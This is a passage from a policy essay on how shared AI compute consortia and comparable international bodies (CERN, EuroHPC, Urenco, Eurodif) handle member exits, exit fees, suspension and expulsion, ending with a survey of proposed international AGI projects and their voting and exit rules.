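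The clause fails when one side is short of cash. Suppose one partner values its half at €300 million but can raise only €150 million before the deadline. If the other partner names a price of €160 million, the first has to sell. Governments are often in that position, because they need a parliament's approval to spend such sums and may have only 30 or 60 days to answer. A foreign partner may also be unable to buy if the host's law restricts who can own the site. A longer deadline gives a partner more time to raise the money, but the chips keep losing value, so the named price would have to fall every month. The clause therefore mainly suits two companies of similar size.

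A member could instead sell its share to an outsider, if the others allow it. Urenco, which enriches uranium, belongs to the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON. Britain announced in 2013 that it would sell its third, and the utilities wanted to sell too. But enrichment can also produce material for weapons, and the treaties behind the company require the three governments to agree on new owners. The governments could not settle the terms, and ownership had not changed by 2025.

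Urenco's owners could tolerate a long wait because the company makes money and pays dividends. Waiting would be worse for the owner of a quarter of a supercomputer, because the chips could lose more than half their value during three years of talks. EuroHPC's statutes forbid a member to transfer its membership without the board's prior agreement. This is a reasonable protection, but the board needs a deadline for its answer.

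### Payment in machine time

The Council of the European Union has a different solution for AI gigafactories in which the Union owns part of the computing equipment. If ownership passes to the consortium after five years or more, the consortium gives the Union access time equal to the equipment's remaining value, instead of cash. When EuroHPC closes, a host that takes over one of its supercomputers has to pay the remaining value in money.

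The rule leaves the valuation open. Suppose the Union owns 17% of equipment that cost €1.2 billion. After five years its book value may be zero. At the cost of buying the same computing power new, the Union's part would be worth about €55 million. The price of time matters as well:

| Value of the Union's part | Price per chip-hour | Use of all 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (book value after five years) | Any | None |
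| €55 million | €2 | About 29 days |
| €55 million | €0.50 | About 114 days |

The lower price is more realistic for five-year-old chips. The regulation also grants this time only to the Union, so a state that paid for an equal part has to secure the same treatment in the hosting agreement. This doesn't affect the current call, in which governments buy time without owning anything.

A consortium could compensate departing members with computing time. The remaining members would need no cash, and the departing member could finish its projects over a year or two. This works when a member leaves because it is short of money or because an upgrade has diluted its share. Computing time is nearly worthless to a member that leaves because it distrusts the operator, unless it can sell the time to someone else.

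### Data, models and know-how

A departing member's own data is the easiest thing to return. Ten petabytes take a little over nine days to copy over a link of 100 gigabits per second, so this should fit into any notice period if the operator cooperates. Deletion is harder to check, because the operator may have backups. A member that encrypted its files from the beginning and holds the keys itself can destroy the keys instead of trusting the operator to delete the files. It should still keep its right to inspect the logs for a while after it leaves, in case someone copied the data earlier.

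Members cannot divide a model they trained together, because a fifth of its parameters is useless, but a full copy works as well as the original. Nobody can prove that a departing member has deleted its copy, so a clause requiring deletion mostly constrains honest members. It makes more sense to let each departing member keep the versions that existed on the day it left, under a licence that limits their use, and to give it no later versions. AI advances so quickly that an old model loses most of its commercial value within a year or two.

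In rough outline, ITER's rules require members to license the inventions they develop for the project to one another, without royalties for publicly funded fusion research. A country that withdraws keeps its right to use the others' inventions and must go on licensing its own. A compute consortium could copy this for training code and shared datasets, so that a member couldn't damage everyone else's work by taking its contribution home. Personal data is an exception. If a health ministry contributed patient records and its own law later requires their deletion, the others may have to retrain a model, and the agreement should specify who pays for that.

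When a consortium's engineers are on loan from its members, a departing member takes back staff who know the equipment's problems, such as why the cooling system fails in summer. The remaining members can protect themselves against this loss by having staff from at least two members trained for every critical job. The departing staff also take with them what they learned about the other members' projects, and confidentiality agreements protect documents better than they protect what people remember.

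The chips are easy to divide physically, but a member that leaves with a fifth of them can't train the model that the whole cluster could, and the remaining four fifths are also less useful.

A member that leaves may also want to keep its vote on a machine it helped to buy. EuroHPC's statutes allow this only for countries that belonged under its original 2018 regulation, and only for machines from that period. The rule fits Switzerland, which helped pay for LUMI and lost its association with the EU's research programmes in 2021. The exit clause doesn't mention access time that a departing state has already paid for.

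A member's exit can change the balance of power among the others. In the gigafactory where two states hold 30 and 20 votes, the smaller state is powerless. If the larger state leaves EuroHPC and its votes lapse, the smaller state's votes rise from 20 to 50 at no extra cost, and it can block any decision that needs 75.

### How one exit can lead to others

Suppose five members split equally the €500 million cost of keeping a machine running for the rest of its life. The total stays the same if members leave, and nobody has to pay to leave. When they signed, each expected its access to be worth more than its share. Their plans have since changed, and they now value access at €150 million, €135 million, €120 million, €110 million and €95 million.

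| Members | Cost for each | Who now pays more than access is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Five | €100m | The member at €95m |
| Four | €125m | The members at €120m and €110m |
| Two | €250m | Both |

Suppose five members split the cost of a €500 million machine equally, and one leaves because the machine is worth €5 million less to it than its €100 million share. The other four must then pay €125 million each, so two more leave, and the remaining two can't afford the machine. The five together valued it at €610 million, €110 million more than it cost. An exit fee of just over €5 million would have kept the first member from leaving, and the others would have stayed too.

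The example assumes that nobody gains from the leaver's time. If the four remaining members share it, each gets a quarter more time. The member at €110 million will stay if the extra time is worth at least €15 million to it, which is about 55% of what it gets from the same amount of time now. A consortium with a long job queue can therefore survive an exit that would ruin one with idle chips, but the queue has often gone by the time members start to leave.

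The members could also keep the fifth by charging it €90 million and the others €102.5 million each. All five would then be better off than if the consortium collapsed. But each member would learn that complaining lowers its bill, and the member at €110 million would have an equally good reason to complain next year.

International organisations rarely collapse through a chain of exits. In a statistical study of 532 organisations, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested the argument that each exit raises costs for the remaining members and so drives them out too. They found that organisations were not significantly more likely to die after a withdrawal, even when several states left. Smaller groups may find it easier to agree, and a messy exit can deter others from leaving.

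Members do sometimes leave one after another. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states, including France, Belgium and Denmark, had followed by 2017 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*). The organisation survived, partly because it could cut staff and projects. A consortium that has to keep paying for a loan and an electricity contract can cut much less.

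Sematech, the American chip-making consortium, set its dues so that they didn't rise when a member left. Fourteen companies founded it in 1987, and the Pentagon matched their money. Each member paid about 1% of its chip sales, subject to a minimum and a maximum. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris soon afterwards. LSI Logic objected that Sematech had moved from joint work on manufacturing to helping equipment suppliers. These departures left Sematech with a slightly smaller budget. A compute consortium could use such a rule to fund its research and support staff, but not to repay its loan or buy electricity.

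Companies also lost little by leaving Sematech, because the suppliers it helped eventually sold their better equipment to everyone. A member that leaves a supercomputer consortium loses its access to the machine, so it has a stronger reason to stay.

### How often members leave, and whether they return

States left international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' 2026 brief. In the 2024 study, an average organisation had a member announce its withdrawal in 1.4% of years, or about once in 70 years. By the brief's estimate, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. States are most likely to leave if their preferences differ from other members' or their power is declining.

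Even if many threats to leave are empty, the board of a compute consortium has to order chips a year or more ahead, and a threat may lead it to buy a smaller machine. If members can take back their notice, they can use it to bargain at little risk. In 2018, President Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, then cancelled it after winning better terms. The consortium could make notice binding from the first day, but it would then lose members whose governments would have changed their minds.

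Organisations die more often than these figures suggest. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ended. The 2024 study counted 136 deaths among its 532 organisations, or about a quarter, because it left out those that merged or had a successor. Withdrawals preceded only 7% of the deaths. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were either dead or what she called zombies, which still exist but achieve little. A compute consortium could become a zombie if its members kept paying for electricity and meetings but never agreed to replace the chips.

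Two results in the 2024 study matter more for a small consortium than the averages. When a founding member withdrew, the organisation's risk of dying in the following year was roughly five times as high, although the data are compatible with anything from 1.4 to 20 times. In most compute consortia, every member is a founder. Exits by economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, but that estimate is too extreme to take literally and probably arises because none of those organisations died the year after.

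The study also excluded two organisations that died with five or fewer members after recent withdrawals, because in such a small body a member leaving and the organisation dying are almost the same event. That made sense for a study of international organisations in general, but a compute consortium with five members is more like the excluded organisations than the typical one.

About half of the members that leave come back, according to the 2026 brief, or 40% according to the 2024 study. As a side effect, Brexit left the United Kingdom outside EuroHPC, because only EU members and countries associated with certain EU programmes could belong. Britain did not associate with the research programme, Horizon Europe, until January 2024, and it joined EuroHPC as a participating state that May. In the meantime it had begun to build its own AI supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, for £225 million.

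Britain received only partial membership. It has not associated with Digital Europe, the programme that pays for much of EuroHPC's hardware, and like Norway it has no vote on where new machines go. EuroHPC did choose a British centre as one of its thirteen AI factory antennas in October 2025. A consortium outside the EU can avoid the original problem by not tying membership to another treaty, so that members don't lose machine time because of a dispute over trade or fishing.

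The remaining members can also require a former member to settle its debts if it wants to return. When the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, it agreed to pay off arrears of about $600 million, which nobody could have forced it to pay while it was outside. A consortium can also charge members for joining late. CERN requires a state that joins late to make a special contribution towards what the others have already spent, and uses it to reduce their payments. Without such a charge, a member of a compute consortium could leave just before an expensive upgrade and come back once the new chips were running.

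### How difficult leaving should be

A consortium that is easy to leave attracts members that aren't sure what its machine will be worth to them. Gaia-X, a project to set common rules for European cloud services, had several hundred members within about two years of its launch. It owned no machine, so a company could leave with no debts and nothing to sell. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it would not renew its membership because it objected to the influence of large American and Chinese cloud companies. The other members carried on, but they lost one of the members that cared most about the original purpose, and its complaint had no consequences for them.

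Making it costly to leave gives the other members more security, but it can keep an unhappy member in the consortium, where it still has a vote and may be able to stall decisions by skipping meetings.

An exit fee can be useful even if some members still leave. In the five-member example, suppose the fifth has not yet signed. It thinks its access is equally likely to be worth €150 million or €40 million, an average of €95 million, and it will find out which before it has to pay its €100 million share. If it can never leave, it expects to lose €5 million and doesn't join.

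A prospective member that can leave for a fee has an even chance of gaining €50 million and an even chance of paying the fee, so it will join if the fee is below €50 million. If the machine turns out to be worth only €40 million to it, it will pay the fee and leave, and the fee will reduce what the other members owe.

| Exit fee | Does the unsure member join? | What happens if it later leaves |
|---|---|---|
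| None | Yes | The others leave one after another |
| €30m | Yes | The others pay €117.5m each and stay |
| €55m | No | It never joined |

With a €30 million fee, the member at €110 million would lose €7.5 million by staying and €30 million by leaving. In this example, any fee between about €12 million and €50 million brings in the unsure member and stops the chain. A consortium won't know its members' valuations this precisely, but the range is wide enough that a rough guess could work. The fee should shrink as the machine ages, because the other members have fewer years of costs left to cover.

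Companies can enforce an exit fee in court, but governments that leave in anger may refuse to pay. To avoid this, members could each pay a deposit at the start and lose it if they leave early. Finance ministries dislike tying up money in this way, and the governments that object most may be the ones that expect to leave.

When a member gives notice, the others also have to decide how generous to be. Research on Brexit, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite, suggests that concessions to a leaver encourage others to follow, while a hard line deters them. The two researchers themselves advise treating an announcement as an opening for talks, since the member may still stay. The consortium can hold talks and still take a hard line if any concession, such as a review of electricity charges, applies to all members and the exit terms stay as signed.

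A replacement member solves more of these problems than a fee does, because it pays a full share and uses the computing time. The agreement could waive the fee for a leaver that finds a successor the other members accept, and require them to decide within about three months. If they reject a suitable candidate for a reason not stated in the agreement, the fee should still be waived.

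## Expelling a member or cutting off its access

The other members of a consortium can shut a member out on a date they choose. Unlike a member that leaves by choice, the excluded member may have no time to prepare, and may find out only when its jobs stop running. There are several ways to shut a member out, which differ mainly in how much the others have to prove and how much the excluded member keeps.

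| Method | Who decides | Evidence needed | What the excluded member can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal expulsion | The board, by the majority in the agreement | A breach that the agreement names, such as an unpaid contribution | Whatever the agreement gives a leaver, and usually a court's view on whether the breach happened |
| Letting an agreement lapse | Either side, by giving notice before the renewal date | None | What it earned before the end date |
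| Suspension | The board, or the operator in an emergency | Often only a suspicion | Its share, and its lost time if the agreement provides for that |
| Quiet denial of service | The operator, host or supplier, without a formal decision | None | Everything on paper, if it can prove that the denial was deliberate |

Formal expulsion is rare, partly because the other members must show that the member broke a rule. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, has expelled only one member since 1949. It removed Russia on 16 March 2022, a day after Russia announced that it would leave. Some of Russia's duties continued after its removal, because the European Court of Human Rights could still hear complaints about anything Russia did in the next six months.

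### CERN and Russia

Russia was never a member state of CERN. It became an observer at the Council in 1991, and its institutes worked on the experiments under a cooperation agreement that took effect in December 2019, according to CERN's *Russian Federation* (2024). The Council therefore had nobody to expel, and it ended the relationship in steps over almost 33 months:

- **8 March 2022:** It suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations.
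- **25 March 2022:** It backed the managers' halt to all exchanges of money, materials and staff, and stopped admitting newcomers from Russian institutes.
- **16 June 2022:** It declared that it intended to end the cooperation agreement when the current term ran out.
- **December 2023:** It confirmed that decision and extended it to every other agreement with Russian institutes.
- **30 November 2024:** The agreements ended.

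In its first resolution on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CERN (2022) cited its convention's ban on military work and a UN vote a week earlier, in which all 23 of its member states had deplored the invasion. It did not accuse any Russian physicist of wrongdoing, at the laboratory or elsewhere, and it acknowledged that many of them opposed the war. A compute consortium that wants to act on such grounds should write them into its agreement. Tying them to a UN General Assembly vote would make it harder for a few members to invent a pretext, though such votes are political too.

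The Council didn't have to prove a breach, because the agreement let either side leave. According to CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the agreement would have renewed automatically for another five years unless either side gave notice at least six months ahead. The June 2022 declaration needed the votes of two thirds of all member states, or 16 of 23. The Council doesn't publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) relays a report that six states, including Italy and Switzerland, abstained in December 2023. If the other 17 all voted in favour and the threshold was the same, the decision passed with one vote more than it needed.

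Moscow called CERN's decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But Moscow had little basis for a claim, since CERN had given the notice that the agreement required.

The long notice period mattered most to the staff. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked with CERN before the invasion, including several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which CERN treated separately. The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reports that by late November 2024 fewer than 350 still had a Russian affiliation, and most of those didn't live in Geneva. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 had found posts at institutes in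 Europe or the United States and could continue. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely go home and to those it needed to run the machines. Others based in Geneva lost their visas along with their affiliation. Roughly 100 doctoral students kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN lost money and equipment as well. Russia had been paying 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, about 4.5% of the experiments' running costs, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. It had also promised 40 to 50 million francs towards upgrades of the collider and its detectors, depending on which CERN official gave the estimate. The other partners now have to cover both. Equipment that Russia had already delivered stayed in place. One detector contains parts machined from more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy's wartime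 stocks, and nobody could return them without taking the detector apart.

The shared computing grid, in which national centres pledge capacity to the experiments, lost its Russian sites on the same day. Piano (2024) calculated for the ALICE experiment that the 2024 pledges were sufficient even without Russia and JINR. That was partly luck, because ALICE had collected only about 60% of the heavy-ion data it had planned for 2023. The grid's coordinating body, WLCG, could not forbid the experiments to keep using Russian sites informally, because they choose which computers they use, including cloud services and volunteers' machines. It could only say that it "strongly discourages" this. An operator that controls every login to a single supercomputer could enforce a ban.

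### The exception for Dubna

JINR is an intergovernmental organisation with sixteen member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff, according to public-record figures that a Ukrainian physicist at CERN gave to Physics Today. CERN had suspended JINR's observer status and new joint projects in March 2022, but the two organisations had their own agreement, due to renew in January 2025.

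In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end that agreement, three short of the required two thirds, according to the article that Meduza republished. An attempt in March had failed in the same way after Germany abstained. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many states abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion. The agreement renewed automatically, so every abstention helped JINR keep it.

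The default decided the outcome: if the agreement had expired unless a majority voted to renew it, the same votes would have ended it, since no more than ten states can have wanted to keep it. Members who fear exclusion should therefore ask for access that renews unless a high majority objects. The EU's gigafactory contracts don't provide this, because governments buy time for a fixed period and any extension depends on the hosting agreement.

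JINR then remained partly excluded. The measures of March 2022 stayed in force, so it could start no new projects and only scientists already working with CERN could take part. It still supplied one of the main computing centres for the CMS experiment. CERN's suspensions run "until further notice", so they continue without another vote. On the Russian side, Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of the Kurchatov Institute, to which most Russian specialists at CERN belonged, forbade his staff to join JINR as a way of returning to CERN.

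### Eurodif and Iran

Eurodif was a company that five countries set up in the 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations at a plant in southern France. Iran held its share through Sofidif, a joint venture with France. According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%. Iran also lent money for the plant and contracted to buy part of its output, so it had separate rights as a lender, a shareholder and a customer.

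| Date | Sum | Payment or ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $1bn | The Shah's government lends money to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant and may buy 10% of the output |
| 1977 | $180m | Iran pays for future enrichment |
| Late 1986 | $330m | France agrees to repay a first part of the loan |
| February 1991 | $110m | Arbitrators order the reactor builder Framatome to pay Iran for unfulfilled contracts |
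| October 1991 | $716m | Arbitrators order Iran to pay Framatome and two other French companies for cancelled power stations |
| End of 1991 | $1.6bn in total | France and Iran settle the loan, with interest |

Iran broke off first. After the 1979 revolution, its new government had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the contract and stopped paying the year the plant started up, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. It then asked for its loan back. The French side replied that Iran owed it more than the $180 million already paid, because Iran had cancelled enrichment that the Shah had ordered.

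The money stayed in France throughout the dispute. The agreements provided for arbitration, and the French companies asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments France owed to Iran while the arbitration went on, according to the case report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. France's highest civil court held in 1984 that creditors could freeze a foreign state's money if it belonged to the same commercial activity as their claim. Framatome, in a separate dispute over the power stations, also applied for a freeze after it won an arbitration award in July 1985, according to *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*.

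Repayment of the loan advanced through political deals when the courts had not moved it forward. MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) reported that Iran's parliament approved international arbitration over the loan in May 1987, as part of the deal that included the $330 million. MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987) reported that a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment that December, just after the two countries had apparently agreed to let each other's embassy staff go home. By the 1991 settlement, seventeen years after the loan, American consumer prices were about 2.8 times as high, so Iran got back less than two thirds of the purchasing power it had lent.

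By 1991 Iran wanted enriched uranium again and demanded delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, although Iran still held its indirect share. Eurodif supplied almost 100 reactors around the world but never delivered any fuel to Iran. Iran has since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

France could defend the refusal, since Iran itself had cancelled the contract. But after 1991 Iran still had its 10% stake and received no uranium, because its right to uranium came from a different document. A member of a compute consortium would be in the same position if its shares were in one contract and its access time in another. The safest drafting attaches the access time to the shares, so that nobody can end a member's access while it still owns them. A delay would also hurt a compute member more than it hurt Iran. Uranium is still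 usable if it arrives twelve years late, but a consortium would have replaced its chips twice in that time.

### EuroHPC's termination rules

The statutes that the European Union adopted for EuroHPC in 2021 let its governing board end the membership of "any member that does not fulfil its obligations". Expulsion counts as general administration, so it requires a smaller majority than choosing the host of a new supercomputer. The Union can veto its own expulsion, and EuroHPC would close if the Union withdrew.

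When a member doesn't pay, the executive director must first give it written notice of the default and a "reasonable period" to fix it. If it still doesn't pay, the director calls a board meeting to decide between expulsion and milder measures. The defaulter's votes remain suspended until it pays, and the other members don't have to cover the gap. The statutes set out this procedure only for financial defaults, so a state that breaks some other obligation has no written right to a warning or a grace period before the vote.

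The statutes also don't mention invasion, sanctions or hostile conduct, so a state that pays its contributions and meets its other duties would be hard to remove for what it does elsewhere. Some non-EU countries, such as Switzerland and Turkey, depend for their membership on association with an EU research or digital programme, and ending that association would in effect expel them without a vote on EuroHPC's board.

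Private members, which are industry associations with no vote on the board, have weaker protection. They must report significant changes in their composition once a year. If the Commission thinks a change is likely to harm the Union's or EuroHPC's interests on security grounds, it can propose that the board end the membership, even if the association has broken no rule. The termination takes effect within six months, or earlier if the board chooses. A negotiating draft from the Council of the EU included "public order" as a second ground, but the final text does not. An expelled association could still ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

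If EuroHPC expels a state, neither its statutes nor the 2026 gigafactory rules settle what happens to that state's computing time. The Council of the European Union made access proportional to contributions but did not change the expulsion clauses. A state that has paid in full for a gigafactory and is then expelled for failing to meet some other duty would have to rely on its purchase contract and the hosting agreement for any claim to computing time.

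### Minutes to cut off, years to appeal

An operator can close a member's account in a minute or two, while a case at the EU's General Court could take eighteen months, nearly a third of the machine's life. A gigafactory's chips lose €50 million in value a month, so a member with a quarter of them would lose €225 million in that time.

The same speed is sometimes necessary. A thief with a 100-gigabit link could copy a two-terabyte model in under three minutes, so the operator can't wait for a board meeting. If a member's account is being used for a cyberattack, every hour of delay harms the victims. An unsafe training run allows a bit more time, but a rule that let the run continue until a court decided the case would let it finish first.

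Members can also use suspension for hold-up, forcing concessions from a partner. Suppose three members suspend the fourth during a budget dispute and use its time themselves. The fourth has a 70% chance of winning full compensation after eighteen months. The three gain time worth €225 million and expect to pay back about €158 million on average, so they come out ahead even though they will probably lose the case. The fourth would do better to concede anything up to €67 million than be suspended. Compensation would have to be about 1.4 times the loss to remove the three members' expected gain.

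A consortium can let the other members use a suspended member's machine time without letting them gain from the suspension. It records each machine-day they use, and they must repay it in machine time if the member returns. This is cheaper than leaving the chips idle. A fair-share scheduler doesn't do this by itself, because it gives an absent member's time to the others and soon stops counting that use.

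The voting rule also matters, because a minority could take control through successive suspensions. Suppose five equal members can suspend a member with two thirds of the votes, and four of them suspend the fifth. If the suspended member's vote no longer counts towards the total, three of the remaining four can suspend another, and two of the remaining three can then suspend a third. Those two would control the whole machine. Keeping suspended votes in the total prevents this, because every suspension then needs four votes. The drawback is that the members could never suspend two cheats at once, so an outsider would have to decide the second case.

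Misuse is hard to prove even when everyone acts in good faith. Encryption that hides a member's jobs from the operator also hides misuse, so the board has to judge from power readings, network traffic and complaints from victims. It is even harder to prove that a training run is unsafe, and rivals who are behind have a motive to conclude that it is. Members would have less to argue about if they agreed in writing, before any of them was ahead, on size limits for training runs or on tests that a model must pass before training continues.

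### Safeguards

**Graduated penalties.** CERN tightened its measures over almost three years, which gave people time to move and teams time to hand over their work. A compute consortium facing a stolen model can't phase in penalties over years, but it can limit their scope. The operator stops a job first, then suspends a user's account, then a project, and cuts off the whole member only as a last resort. Pausing a suspect training run is enough, because the run can save its progress and continue later. The saved copy should stay encrypted with a key that the other members don't hold.

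Time limits keep a suspension from turning into an unofficial expulsion. The operator could suspend a member on its own for 72 hours, and two thirds of all members could extend that by thirty days. Access would then return automatically unless an outside arbiter had ruled against the member. At CERN, by contrast, a suspension continues until somebody ends it. For a member with a quarter share of the gigafactory, the limits would reduce the cost of a wrongful suspension from €225 million to about €14 million.

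**Escrowed money.** Because the loss is now capped, the members can set the compensation aside in advance. If the other three each deposit about €5 million with a neutral bank, the money covers the worst case, and the bank pays when the arbiter tells it to. Iran's loan had no such protection, since the people who owed the money and the courts that could freeze it were both French. Sanctions could still block a payment from escrow if the bank had to obey them.

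The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs a major commercial arbitration service, can appoint an emergency arbitrator who normally rules within fifteen days. That is within the thirty-day limit, provided the arbitrator can see logs that the operator could not edit.

Arbitration is weakest when a ruling must be enforced against a state. Niger took control of the Somaïr uranium mine and kept the uranium, although Orano, the French company that succeeded the owner of the Eurodif plant, holds a majority stake in the mine. In September 2025 a tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium, according to Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger* (2025). Two months later Niger's military ruler said the country would put it on the market. An arbiter for a shared machine could enforce its rulings somewhat better if it held enough administrator keys to reopen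 a suspended member's account jointly with that member. This would work against an operator or a majority of members, but not against a host that switches off the power.

Members can agree that each keeps a guaranteed minimum, perhaps a tenth of its computing time, during any dispute that isn't about the security of that minimum, along with supervised access to its own data. A ministry could then keep a public service running while it argued about a training run. The gigafactory rules already guarantee reserved computing resources for Union-funded research projects, but not for the states, so each state has to negotiate a minimum in its own agreement. The minimum needs an end date, since otherwise a member could stop paying and keep it indefinitely. After a theft, it should run on new accounts, because the thief may have the old passwords.

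An operator could avoid all these rules by withholding compute without announcing it. The members could deal with this by measuring what they receive. If a member has jobs waiting but gets less than 90% of its entitlement over thirty days, without a published reason that applies to everyone, the agreement would treat the shortfall as a suspension. The member could then go to the arbiter and claim from the escrow account without proving that the operator intended the shortfall.

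## What proposals for international compute pools say about votes, leaders and exit

Members can agree on safeguards like these most easily before they have built anything. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international AI bodies far larger than any existing consortium, and none of those bodies has a machine yet. They explain at length why governments should join, but most write much less about how those governments would vote, dismiss a director or leave.

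### Seven designs

In *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European laboratory for general-purpose AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion going to data centres. They argue that European companies are slow to adopt AI partly because they don't trust the systems on offer, and that a public laboratory could build systems that outsiders can check. Abecassis and colleagues propose a shared programme for mid-sized powers in an Oxford-led memo. They worry that a country without its own advanced AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and fall behind.

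Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies train the largest models together. He compares this partnership with a project run by one government and a project run by companies, and ranks it best on legitimacy, safety, misuse and the risk of conflict, second on security and last on feasibility.

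*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that weighted votes by investment. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of the most advanced models outside it. The main aims are to gain a temporary monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

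Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) also base their proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, on a monopoly, in which one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could train advanced AI. They think checking finished models comes too late, because a system could become dangerous during training.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, possibly for decades. (David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not the Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford-led memo.) The agreement would pool control over chips, but owners would keep the chips themselves in monitored buildings. Monitoring would cover any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s. They propose this because they consider even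 a 10% chance of human extinction from superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) unacceptable.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests leaving AGI development to companies and opening their shares to investors around the world, under rules that a government sets.

Forethought and Bostrom tie control to ownership. The other five designs compare as follows:

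| Design | Votes | Head | Host | Leaving | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | One representative per state, votes partly weighted by investment, supermajority for major decisions | Board appoints and replaces the executive director | Not chosen | No terms, only a reference to CERN's seven-year minimum | Loss of votes, then of access, then of membership |
| Abecassis and colleagues | No rule | No rule, but leaders should have autonomy | A few core sites among the members | No terms | No rule |
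| Belfield | The US government decides after consulting allies | No rule | United States | Allies may withdraw | No rule |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No rule | No rule | A neutral country such as Singapore | No terms | No rule, but chip export controls against members that don't comply |
| Scher and colleagues | US and China, by consensus | Council appoints for four years, renewable once, and can recall | Each country, under monitoring | Twelve months' notice and surrender of chips | No rule, but the council can call for sanctions or take hardware |

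Some of the gaps are deliberate. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and the detailed rules, and offer their consortium as one possible future. Abecassis and colleagues say they don't want to pre-empt the founding members' choices. But they ask for rapid decisions without the long search for consensus that has slowed other joint projects, and for leaders who can run the programme without constant government approval.

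A short memo can reasonably leave the rules to negotiators, but until somebody proposes a voting rule, nobody can tell which countries would join the partnership or how much money it could raise. A country the size of Portugal, for example, would join only if it could block the sale of the machine.

### The limits of the CERN analogy

Advocates of pooling often cite CERN because for decades it has let governments share the cost of machines that none could have afforded alone. Belfield accepts this part of the comparison. Accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and AI clusters are doing the same.

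Belfield concludes that a joint AI project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that rivals could take part in CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station because these are scientific projects with little military use, whereas advanced AI is useful to armies and spies, and a thief can copy it.

CERN's convention supports him. It forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so members have little to fear from a partner learning too much, and a state that leaves can still read everything the others discover. A frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its best models secret, so a member that left would lose far more, and its staff would know things the others didn't want to share.

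CERN also has no commercial rivals that build larger colliders and hire away its physicists, whereas a public AI laboratory would have to bid against the richest companies in the world for staff. CERN's members can take years over a decision because a collider runs for decades, while a generation of AI chips lasts about four years.

Petropoulos and colleagues borrow less from CERN than their title suggests. Their proposed laboratory would resemble CERN mainly in how it pools money. It would take its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives its programme directors wide freedom. To protect secrets, it would have two kinds of membership. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud services and basic research. The founders would be European states plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom,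 Switzerland and Canada.

Secrecy is also the weak point of the MAGIC proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments can keep a large project secret, since the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the public didn't know its purpose until the end of the war. But an AI consortium would mostly worry about rivals, and the Manhattan Project failed to hide the bomb from its main rival, the Soviet Union. Belfield brings up Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the project.

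Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads it, and allies have joined in three tiers that set how much they pay, how much technology they receive and when they get their aircraft. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The F-35 programme also shows what can happen when a junior partner falls out with the leader. Turkey joined in 2002, and its companies made hundreds of the jet's parts. When Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in July 2019, the United States removed it from the programme. Turkey says it had paid about $1.4 billion, and the jets already built for it stayed in America. An ally that helped pay for an AI cluster in Texas would be in the same position if it fell out with the United States, except that its chips would lose most of their value while it argued about a refund.

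### Votes, and whether states would give up control

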